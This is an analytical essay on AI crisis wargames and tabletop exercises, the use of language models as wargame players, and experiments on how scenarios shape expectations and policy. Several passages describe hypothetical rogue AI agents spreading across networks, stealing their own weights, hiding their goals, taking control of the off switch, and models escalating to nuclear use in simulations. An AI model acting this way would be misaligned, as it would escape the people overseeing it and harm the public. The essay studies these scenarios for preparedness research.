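Players assume present-day technology, so the scenario sets agents far more capable than any known in 2025 against the defences of 2025. The scenario's date has since passed without such an attack, but RAND never presented the exercise as a forecast.

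The four sessions had 50 participants. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the fourth session. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, including 15 junior ones. The third session had 11 analysts and one official. RAND wanted a mix of backgrounds, and analysts may well spot problems that a minister would miss, but it would be misleading to describe the results as what officials want. Smith and colleagues often say how many sessions raised a point but not which ones, so readers cannot compare the officials' session with the others.

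### What the players asked for

Players in every session wanted to know who had launched the attack, because the best response depended on the attacker and the US could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks.

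Players therefore asked for a way to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly. They also wanted experts who could examine an unfamiliar model at short notice, and many pointed out that most such experts work for private companies. Because they were unsure about further attacks, players favoured more aggressive action, even if it was itself disruptive.

In all four sessions, players tried to shut down infected machines and found they did not know how. They had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure and doubted that the government could coordinate a shutdown with the many companies involved, some of them foreign. They asked for targeted shutdown plans, and some suggested physical off switches in case the agents had taken over the software.

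In turn 2, the players made more drastic requests. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, a private channel to China, and weapons to use against the agents. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulses. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications and asked for a secure alternative. Above all, the players wanted a detailed response plan, and said the US had not done the thinking needed to write one.

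Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and players disagreed. Some thought that citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Both sides were responding to the same script, so the design prompted the question but did not determine their answers.

### Which requests came from the script

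The design had much more influence on the finding that a response might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues attribute this to how far the agents had spread through the world's computer systems. The players were probably right about that situation, but the designers created it, and the exercise provides no evidence that agents could spread that far.

Several of the costliest requests followed from how the script portrayed the AI agents. Players needed backup systems because the agents were inside the main ones, and they considered electromagnetic pulses because there was no single building to disconnect. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, found serious problems with such pulses in a separate study of last-resort options. Players also asked for a way to understand a rogue AI's psychology because the agents didn't speak and had no known motive.

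The published list includes no measures to stop agents from stealing their own weights or to have cloud companies check who rents their chips. Such measures might have kept the agents from spreading, but they could no longer help by the time the exercise began. Asking players to work backwards is meant to correct this problem. However, in the two sessions where Smith and colleagues report such a discussion, players discussed off switches for connected products, which are also used after an attack has begun.

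The request for faster attribution is better supported by evidence from outside the exercise. In July 2026 OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so it is realistic for a scenario to leave officials unsure who is responsible. The designers also told players to assume today's defences, but at least some players in every session noticed that this left out AI-enabled cyberdefence and said the country would need it.

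### Different crises, different requests

In the Two Moonshots scenario, the Chinese government starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In turn 2, a US company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. Across six sessions, players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and they considered giving AI companies access to classified data (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

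The format was the same as in Robot Insurgency, but China was now the rival in a race, so players asked for ways to go faster. The design did not dictate their choices, which also depended on their own beliefs. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the US lead for an understanding with China.

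Viral Uplift had a larger sample, with 119 participants in ten sessions. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, and a pandemic follows while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That is sensible, but any pandemic exercise would probably produce the same priority. The players' argument over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them was more revealing.

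RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila used the Day After method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so ministers who act against the company have to admit their own mistake.

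No AI agent escapes in this scenario, and the officials' requests were closer to ordinary government work. They wanted an agreed threshold for declaring a crisis, because without one they spent their time debating what they were facing. They asked for a review of important systems' exposure and for government experts who could assess a model without relying on its developer. They also wanted developers to share more information, and noted that public funding could give a government leverage to get it.

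Turn 2 removed much of that leverage by introducing an equally capable model that anyone could download. The same officials then had no single company to press, and preventing misuse became much harder. This comes close to testing the effect of changing a premise, but the officials had already spent an hour on the crisis, so the new model was not the only change.

The Institute for Security and Technology's April 2025 role-play combined a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory with signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and reports that China might have discovered AGI. Peter Huang, who complained that the government had no plan, added that it seemed impossible to write one that covered every threat. RAND's players, who had one crisis to deal with, asked for such a plan. The number of emergencies in the script may explain this difference better than governments'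 ability to plan does.

Two other exercises concern the race to build advanced AI. In *Intelligence Rising*, players explore possible AI futures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games over four years. It concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. Running so many games helps show that a pattern is not peculiar to one group of players. But the people who ran the games also drew the lessons, and repeating the same game cannot reveal a bias in its rules.

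*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a participant's account of playing a rogue AI opposite a US president in a game based on *AI 2027*. The game assumes that AI develops as fast as it does in that scenario, so its lessons are conditional on that speed.

| Exercise | What the design took as given | What players or organisers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Agents spread worldwide within a week; defences stay as they are; motive unknown | Attribution, targeted shutdown, backup systems, ways to counterattack, a channel to China |
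| Two Moonshots | China aims for AGI in 12 months; a US company says it has arrived | Ways to check technical claims, closer work with companies; faster US progress or an understanding with China |
| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus has caused a pandemic | Biological surveillance, early warning, intelligence on who is seeking such weapons |
| European exercises | Criminals misuse a state-backed model, then a downloadable rival appears | Crisis thresholds, security reviews, independent testing, information from developers |
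| Institute for Security and Technology | Possible loss of control, foreign interference and a Chinese breakthrough, all uncertain | Better frameworks for human oversight, coordination and decisions |
| Intelligence Rising | Players explore AI futures in a game about racing | International cooperation |

Some requests recur across exercises with different premises. Players in Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises, for example, all wanted the government to be able to assess an AI system itself. This agreement makes the request more convincing, and it may be a candidate for a no-regret measure. But all three scenarios confront players with a technical puzzle they cannot solve in the room, so the designs may have encouraged the request. An exercise in which the government already had good technical advice might show whether such advice leads to better decisions.

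A format without an emergency produces a different kind of advice. Cass-Beggs and da Mota proposed regulation and international cooperation as remedies, based on a full-day workshop in which participants had no emergency to handle.

### Testing a premise with a wargame

These comparisons suggest that the design has a large effect on what players request, but they cannot measure that effect because the exercises also differ in threat, players, country and date. To isolate the effect of one premise, designers would have to run two versions of the same exercise, differing only in that premise, and assign groups to them at random.

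RAND plans to move in this direction. Smith and colleagues say that players in future sessions of Robot Insurgency might be able to trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. They want to see which capabilities help. The first four sessions already differed slightly, because the designers made small changes to the scenario and its options as they went along.

Other researchers have already used wargames as experiments. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a nuclear crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a team had a secret way to hack its rival's nuclear command system and whether the team's own system had a weakness. The weakness created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons, although a country that fears for its command system might be expected to strike first. Teams that could hack the rival tended to plan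 more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces, apparently because they trusted the hack too much.

The result was useful because the opposite result was possible. But in Robot Insurgency no group faced contained agents, so its results could not have shown that worldwide spread made players pessimistic.

Changing a technical premise sometimes makes little difference. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, ran crisis simulations in which countries had different levels of AI capability. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that these differences had no observable effect on strategy, as players generally combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools whatever level they had. The finding may not apply to a premise such as speed of spread, which could leave players no time to use those tools.

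Experiments with people are expensive, and many are too small. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, find that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they have reviewed lack adequate statistics and have too few comparison runs. They add that games give players a strong bias towards action. Players who have set aside an afternoon to respond to a crisis are unlikely to recommend waiting for more information.

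Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that when designers run a game only once or twice, much of its value is in how and why players reach their decisions. The players' discussion may reveal, for example, which intelligence they ignored. On this view, the argument about China in Robot Insurgency is more informative than the list of equipment at the end, because it exposes a real conflict between two responses that analysts can examine whether or not the agents' spread is realistic.

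### Language models as players

Replacing people with language models would make experiments much faster, because a model can play hundreds of games in the time it takes to schedule one with a cabinet secretary. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes one such system. IQT, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built it to play open-ended wargames. It can assist human players, play their opponents, or run entire games by itself to explore possible outcomes.

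Attempts to automate players predate language models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) note in *Human vs. Machine* that early US military attempts to replace people with computer models produced more "rational" play but also more use of nuclear weapons. They compared language models with human teams in a fictional crisis between the US and China. The human participants were 107 national security experts, according to the Hoover Institution's summary. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', so a planner could not simply replace the experts with models.

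Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes another simulation, in which all five language models escalated in ways that were difficult to predict and some used nuclear weapons. In a later study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, three leading models played 21 matches against one another, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, according to Panda and Reddie.

The researchers disagree about the cause. Panda and Reddie point to the models' training texts, which contain much more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. Payne suspects the cause is training in which people rate a model's answers. But in the Stanford simulation, the most aggressive and unpredictable model was the only one without this training.

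League and Dawson suggest that the games themselves may be responsible. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out other explanations. Their result is still a warning to anyone who asks a model to play a rogue AI. If the instructions tell the model to spread, its attempts to do so reveal very little about what a real agent would choose to do.

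Running a game more times does not remove a model's bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred readings will agree closely but all be too high. In their Napoleonic games, the models had France invade Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. A model that repeats history in this way is little help in a crisis that has no precedent.

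In July 2026, members of Congress played a CSIS exercise against an AI agent that represented Beijing in a 2027 crisis over Taiwan. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent of the same name was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten possible targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports, causing delays of roughly three to five days there, and later attacked software that the Americans had left undefended.

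CSIS notes that the attack on the ports resembled the work of the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon, and concludes that a trained agent can imitate Beijing effectively. The resemblance is weak evidence, because the agent had learned from records of Chinese operations. The gaps in the American team's defences were also partly a result of the rules, since a defender with few tokens and ten targets will always leave something exposed. CSIS recommends better sharing of cyber threat information and long-term grants for state and local defences. These may be good policies, but the game did not compare them with any alternative. CSIS also recommends that Congress fund more games with AI agents.

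A separate test suggests more caution about AI opponents. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe, who heads the wargaming programme at George Mason University's National Security Institute, evaluated one in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. Wolfe thinks the approach is promising, but the AI struggled to represent leaders' psychology and friction between institutions. It also acted more rationally than Russia, whose behaviour in real crises has been volatile.

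The risks increase when a model is also the umpire, because the same system can then produce both an attack and the report that it worked. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that a model's rulings can cause escalation even if the players do not seek it. He argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response unless outsiders can audit its safety case, a documented argument that the system is fit for that use. For now, he would use such games only to find faults in AI agents that might influence real decisions.

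Panda and Reddie see more room for AI, as long as people make the decisions. They suggest using models to draft the messages that players receive, check a scenario for contradictions and organise notes afterwards. The check for contradictions could be especially valuable in an AI crisis exercise. Before officials play, a model could check whether the script explains where each copy of the agent runs and who pays for the computers.

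### An experiment on speed of spread

Robot Insurgency could be turned into an experiment with two versions that differ only in how fast the agents spread. Both would open with agents running on 1,000 hijacked computers at three companies. In the fast version, an expert says that the number is doubling every day. In the slow version, it doubles every 30 days. If *T* is the doubling time in days, then after *t* days the agents control

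1,000 × 2^(*t*/*T*) computers.

Ten doublings take them past a million. That means ten days in the fast version and about ten months in the slow one.

Players should give their main answers at the start, when both versions have 1,000 infected computers. After a week, the fast version would have 128,000 and the slow one about 1,200, so nobody could tell whether players were reacting to the speed of the spread or its size.

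Each player would privately divide 100 points among a fixed list of preparedness measures, and the group would then agree on a joint division. The list should include measures that RAND's players requested, such as attribution and backup systems, and some that RAND's script made useless, such as identity checks by cloud companies. Facilitators would read from the same text in both versions, and the organisers would assign sessions to versions by lot, keeping a similar share of officials in each.

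The number of sessions matters more than the number of players, because people in the same room influence one another. Suppose the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. A standard approximation gives the sessions needed for each version as

15.7 ÷ *d*²,

where *d* is the difference between the two versions' average scores, divided by the typical variation between sessions (the standard deviation). Detecting a large effect, with *d* equal to 1, would take 16 sessions per version, or 32 in all. With ten players in each, that is 320 people. An effect half as large would need 126 sessions. The smaller experiment looks feasible for an organisation that has already run hundreds.

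If players in the slow version moved their points from backup systems to identity checks, the case for backup systems would depend partly on how fast agents can spread, and a ministry would have reason to check the technical evidence before paying for them. If attribution received about the same number of points in both versions, its value would seem to depend little on speed, and the ministry could start on it sooner.

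## Does reading a crisis scenario change what people expect and what they want done?

The proposed experiment with fast and slow agents would show how one premise affects what players ask for. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run simpler tests in which people read or imagine a story and then answer questions. These tests suggest that a story fairly reliably makes an event seem more likely, but its effect on what people want done varies a great deal with the topic. Most participants were students or members of the public, and very few were officials.

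### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) describes two experiments with undergraduates. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' forecasts of its overall record did not differ.

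Some of the students also had to explain why the imagined event had happened, but this made no further difference. Carroll therefore attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If that is right, a crisis scenario can make its events seem more likely to readers without giving them any good argument for its premises.

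Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found a similar effect for events in people's own lives, in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982). People who imagined being arrested, for example, then thought it more likely to happen to them. The researchers also went door to door in Arizona, telling some householders about the advantages of cable television and asking others to imagine enjoying it themselves. About 47% of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who were only told about it. But deciding to spend public money on a disaster that may never come is much harder than subscribing to cable television, which is cheap, enjoyable and a household's own choice.

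How easily people can imagine examples of a rare event also affects how they treat it. In two experiments in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder case with a DNA match. They gave more weight to the defendant's claim that the match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Officials have no long record of AI crises to help them judge how likely one is, so they may be open to the same influence after spending two hours in a vivid scenario.

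### A detailed story can mislead in both directions

Detail helps readers imagine a story, but each added detail also makes the story less likely to come true, as Eli Lifland accepts in the case of *AI 2027*. Even professional forecasters can miss this. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 of them at a congress in Istanbul in 1982 and published the results a year later in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations.

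The second group gave an estimate more than three times as high. But an invasion and a break in relations cannot be more likely than a break in relations alone, because every future with both events includes the break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story feel more believable. Each forecaster saw only one version, and some might have noticed the problem if they had seen both. Readers of a crisis scenario are in the same position, since they rarely see the outcome alone alongside the full scenario.

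Some arithmetic shows how large the error can be. Suppose a disaster requires six things: AI takes over AI research, acquires the wrong goals, hides them, keeps its developer's trust, gains control of the off switch, and then turns on people. If each has an 80% chance and none affects the others, the chance that all six happen is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

A reader who found every step convincing might come away thinking that the story will probably happen, when it probably will not.

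The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose there are ten separate routes to the same disaster, each with only a 3% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26, also 26%.

An official who reads about one route to disaster and correctly judges it very unlikely would be wrong to dismiss the disaster itself. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the Sable story by pointing to the many options an AI would have.

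Both calculations assume that the parts are independent, which they rarely are in practice. If the first of the six steps raises the chance of each later one to 95%, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or about 62%. Critics can therefore make almost any future look unlikely by multiplying many percentages as if the steps were independent.

The ten routes may also share a step. Suppose that all of them require an escaped agent to get enough chips to run itself, that this has a 10% chance, and that each route then works 30% of the time. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now

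0.1 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

More routes cannot raise this total further, because none of them works without the chips. A reader deciding how seriously to take the Sable argument will therefore learn more by looking for steps the routes share than by counting routes.

Considering several scenarios does not by itself solve the problem. In one exercise reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists on Canada to consider various ways in which Quebec might leave the country or stay. As they imagined each possibility in more detail, they found more of them plausible, until their probabilities added up to well over 100%. The exercise most affected the more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, and it made their forecasts worse.

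Contrasting scenarios are still useful for exploring a problem, but the organisers should not treat the players' impressions afterwards as estimates of how likely each scenario is. To get estimates, they could ask each player to divide 100% among the scenarios and "none of these".

### Do stories about AI make people more worried?

Reading a crisis scenario generally does change both, at least for a short time. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia. Each read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition or a harmful chatbot. Some stories followed one victim and others gave statistics. Concern rose after every story, and rose slightly more after those with a single victim, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve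 agent designed by AI. It was also the only one about a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic AI risks. After reading it, participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith that testing can make AI safe. The study was inconclusive on whether their views changed about loss of control, the premise that crisis scenarios most often dramatise. The group was small, and participants answered different questions about loss of control before and after reading, so the study could have missed a real change.

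The same researchers gave 718 other people neutral articles about AI, some of which described it in human terms, as something that thinks and decides. This wording made little or no difference to most of the answers. In a single sitting, a text's claims about AI seem to affect readers more than whether it makes AI sound like a person. Critics often complain that describing AI in human terms misleads the public, and it may do so over years of exposure.

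A survey at a public event comes closest to testing one of the scenarios directly. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 audience members' answers before and after the event. They were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

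Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The survey had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Soares, who gave the talk, also helped write the study. A general eagerness to please the speaker would not obviously explain the gap between newcomers and experts, but ten experts are too few to show that expertise protects people from a persuasive story.

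Only one experiment, a very small one, seems to have used a scenario like those in government exercises. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* split 42 members of an online discussion group into two halves. One half imagined being the US president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough, and then everyone estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The results tentatively suggest that imagining the scenario raised estimates of cooperation. This would be surprising, since many people worry that such scenarios encourage a race, but groups of about 21 could easily differ by chance.

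### From worry to policy

People who find a risk more real do not necessarily want the government to do more about it. The clearest evidence comes from Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026). *The As-If Machine* describes an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. Participants give some details about themselves. The system then writes an opening and suggests short continuations as they continue the story.

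In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, participants wrote about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist after cuts to training grants. In the second, with 894, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. The researchers compared them with people who read a story by an expert on the same subject, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

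Writing the personal story made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but its effect on policy views was very different. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. A difference of 0.67 means the average participant scored higher than about three-quarters of the comparison group, while a difference of 0.10 is barely noticeable.

| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
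|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More support for policy, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less divisive. Among other differences, the second experiment measured policy views with seven questions instead of two, so part of the contrast may come from better measurement. In the first experiment, the story changed the policy views of people who knew little about science funding but had almost no effect on those who knew more.

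A climate experiment fits the same pattern. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report or an AI-generated letter from the future, which for some parents appeared to come from their own child. The letters increased the parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity. One letter may not be enough to shift views on climate change that most Americans formed long ago.

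An AI emergency is probably more like the satellite attack, because it is technical and few people have settled views about how to respond. Scenarios may therefore influence AI policy more than usual for now, and less once the subject becomes familiar or partisan. Nobody has tested this directly.

What people want done may also depend on whether they think it could work. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation on existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Among 1,200 Americans, fear was a major driver of support for a pause in AI development, but conveying that regulation could work seemed even more important for support for regulation. A scenario about an unstoppable AI agent is frightening but also suggests that ordinary measures are useless, so it might win more support for halting AI than for inspections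 or response plans.

Message tests also suggest that people prefer specific proposals. In August 2026, the research firm Engagious presented Americans with AI's current problems and future risks. *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) reports that conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation afterwards, but were more receptive to specific interventions than to "more regulation" in general. Liberals also liked the specific measures, though some doubted that companies would comply or that the government would enforce them competently.

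Extinction may be a poor subject for winning public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 participants and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate an AI takeover to their own lives. They think this weakens *AI 2027* because its pace feels unrealistic to most readers.

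They advocate a particular communication strategy, and one of them works for the Centre for Future Generations, which publishes its own scenarios. They also ran their test before the break-ins of 2026. Still, the finding is compatible with the earlier experiments, because a story can convince people that a danger is real without making it their priority.

### Killer robots and dystopias

Research on popular fiction gives mixed results. Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans in 2018. They describe the results in Good Authority, a political science publication. They varied whether the survey used the phrase "killer robots" and whether it asked about science fiction films before or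 after the weapons.

Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found the same for the label in an earlier survey, and concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are frightening. But people who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the survey had just reminded them of the films. They chose what to watch, so the films may not have caused their opinions. The stronger opposition after a reminder is better evidence that the films had some influence, though only on a small group of enthusiasts.

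In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) found a broader effect. They ran three experiments with 272 adults and more than 700 people of college age. Some participants read an extract from *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a cruel government, and watched scenes from the film. In the first experiment, others did the same with *Divergent*, a similar story. Both groups were about eight percentage points more willing to justify violent political action than people who saw nothing.

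Scenes from the *Fast and Furious* action films had no such effect, so violence on the screen did not explain the change. In the third experiment, some participants read and watched news about real violent protests in Thailand, and their attitudes hardly changed, as the researchers explain in Good Authority.

The evidence from the third experiment is weaker than that summary suggests. According to Jones and Paris's online appendix, people who saw *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest and armed rebellion only about five points more justifiable than people who saw nothing did, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between the fiction and news groups was clearer. With all three experiments combined, the increase was six or seven points on each question. The researchers also found no sign that dystopian fiction reduced trust in politicians, though many people assume it does.

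The participants seem to have taken a moral from the story, that violence against an unjust government can be right, and applied it outside the fiction. The films about robots may have had less effect because a general fear of machines doesn't imply a position on a weapons treaty. Crisis scenarios often have a moral too. If only drastic action could have saved humanity in the plot, readers might become more willing to accept drastic action in general, whether or not the plot's technical premises are sound.

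### Do extreme scenarios distract from present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. A comparison group saw no headlines. The other participants saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits.

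The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose a little. People still thought present harms much more likely than a catastrophe.

One exception came in the second experiment, where people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that a few headlines do not distract individual readers from present harms. Becoming absorbed in a long story might have a different effect.

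The critics' more serious worry is about institutions, because a person can be anxious about two problems at once, but ministers have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. American planners who worked mainly from terrorism scenarios produced a list of capabilities that leaned towards terrorism, even though they may still have cared about floods.

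*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions several steps in the distraction argument. For example, investment in AI and talk of extinction both grew after the release of ChatGPT, so the talk need not have caused the investment. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible if people discuss only future systems in very abstract terms and openly play down current harm. Many AI crisis scenarios do not fit that description. The criminals in "Decentralised mayhem", for instance, exploit security weaknesses that small organisations already have.

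### How far the results apply to officials

Researchers have rarely studied what policymakers think about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which surveyed 690 local officials. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a story about losing control of AI changes what officials believe or fund.

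The closest evidence comes from an experiment on almost every US state legislator, reported in Schiff and Schiff (2024), *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to send about 7,300 legislators one of six emails about AI, with an invitation to an online seminar. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of faulty facial recognition. Others offered expert information, or only basic facts about the think tank.

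Legislators who were emailed a story were 30% more likely to engage than those who received the basic facts, and about as likely as those who received expert information. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending the seminar. The experiment shows that a story can get a politician's attention, but not that the politician believed it or changed a vote. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any law on AI were more likely to respond, whichever kind of email they received.

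Adam Zelizer measured legislators' positions on real bills. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, he describes briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature on randomly chosen bills. He found that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so new information can influence people who never attended a briefing. His study used policy briefings rather than stories, but an AI exercise could spread its premises in the same way. If the only committee member who understands AI leaves the exercise convinced that agents cannot be shut down, the others may accept that view.

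The results on expectation probably apply to officials too. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters and Tetlock's specialists were professionals, and they made the same kind of error as students. The Harvard survey and the science-funding experiment suggest that knowing the subject may give some protection, but most ministers know much more about government than about AI agents, so they resemble the newcomers, whose views changed most.

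The effect of a scenario on what officials want done is much less certain. Officials have advisers who can challenge a story, existing policies to defend, and budgets that force them to choose, all of which should weaken the effect. But exercises may strengthen it, because officials spend hours on a crisis with colleagues who take it seriously and have to make decisions in it, whereas members of the public in these experiments usually spent a few minutes alone with a text.

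Most of the experiments also measured opinions immediately afterwards, while governments take months to write a budget or a law. An effect that fades within a week would matter little unless the official had already signed something. Organisers could test quite cheaply whether the effect lasts by privately asking every player, before the exercise, straight after it and six months later, how likely the scenario's main premise is and which measures they would fund.

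## Did earlier crisis scenarios change what governments prepared for?

Finding out whether a scenario changes a budget or a law requires historical cases, because experiments can only show how a story affects people over the next hour. Four earlier cases are documented well enough to examine: a 1983 film about a hacker, a long series of warnings about an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a 2001 American exercise about smallpox, and a 2016 British exercise about influenza.

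It is hard to prove that a scenario caused a policy, because scenarios get the most attention when officials are already worried. If a government buys vaccine after a smallpox exercise, existing worry may have led to both the exercise and the purchase. The evidence is strongest when records show that a decision-maker saw the scenario, acted on it, and would probably not have done so otherwise.

### "WarGames" and a question from the president

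In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game about nuclear war, and the computer comes close to launching real missiles. KCRW's *The Secret History of Cyber War* recounts that President Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David in 1983, and that the journalist Fred Kaplan opens his book *Dark Territory* with Reagan's reaction.

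According to Kaplan, Reagan described the plot a few days later at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984, fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a national security directive on protecting the government's computers and communications.

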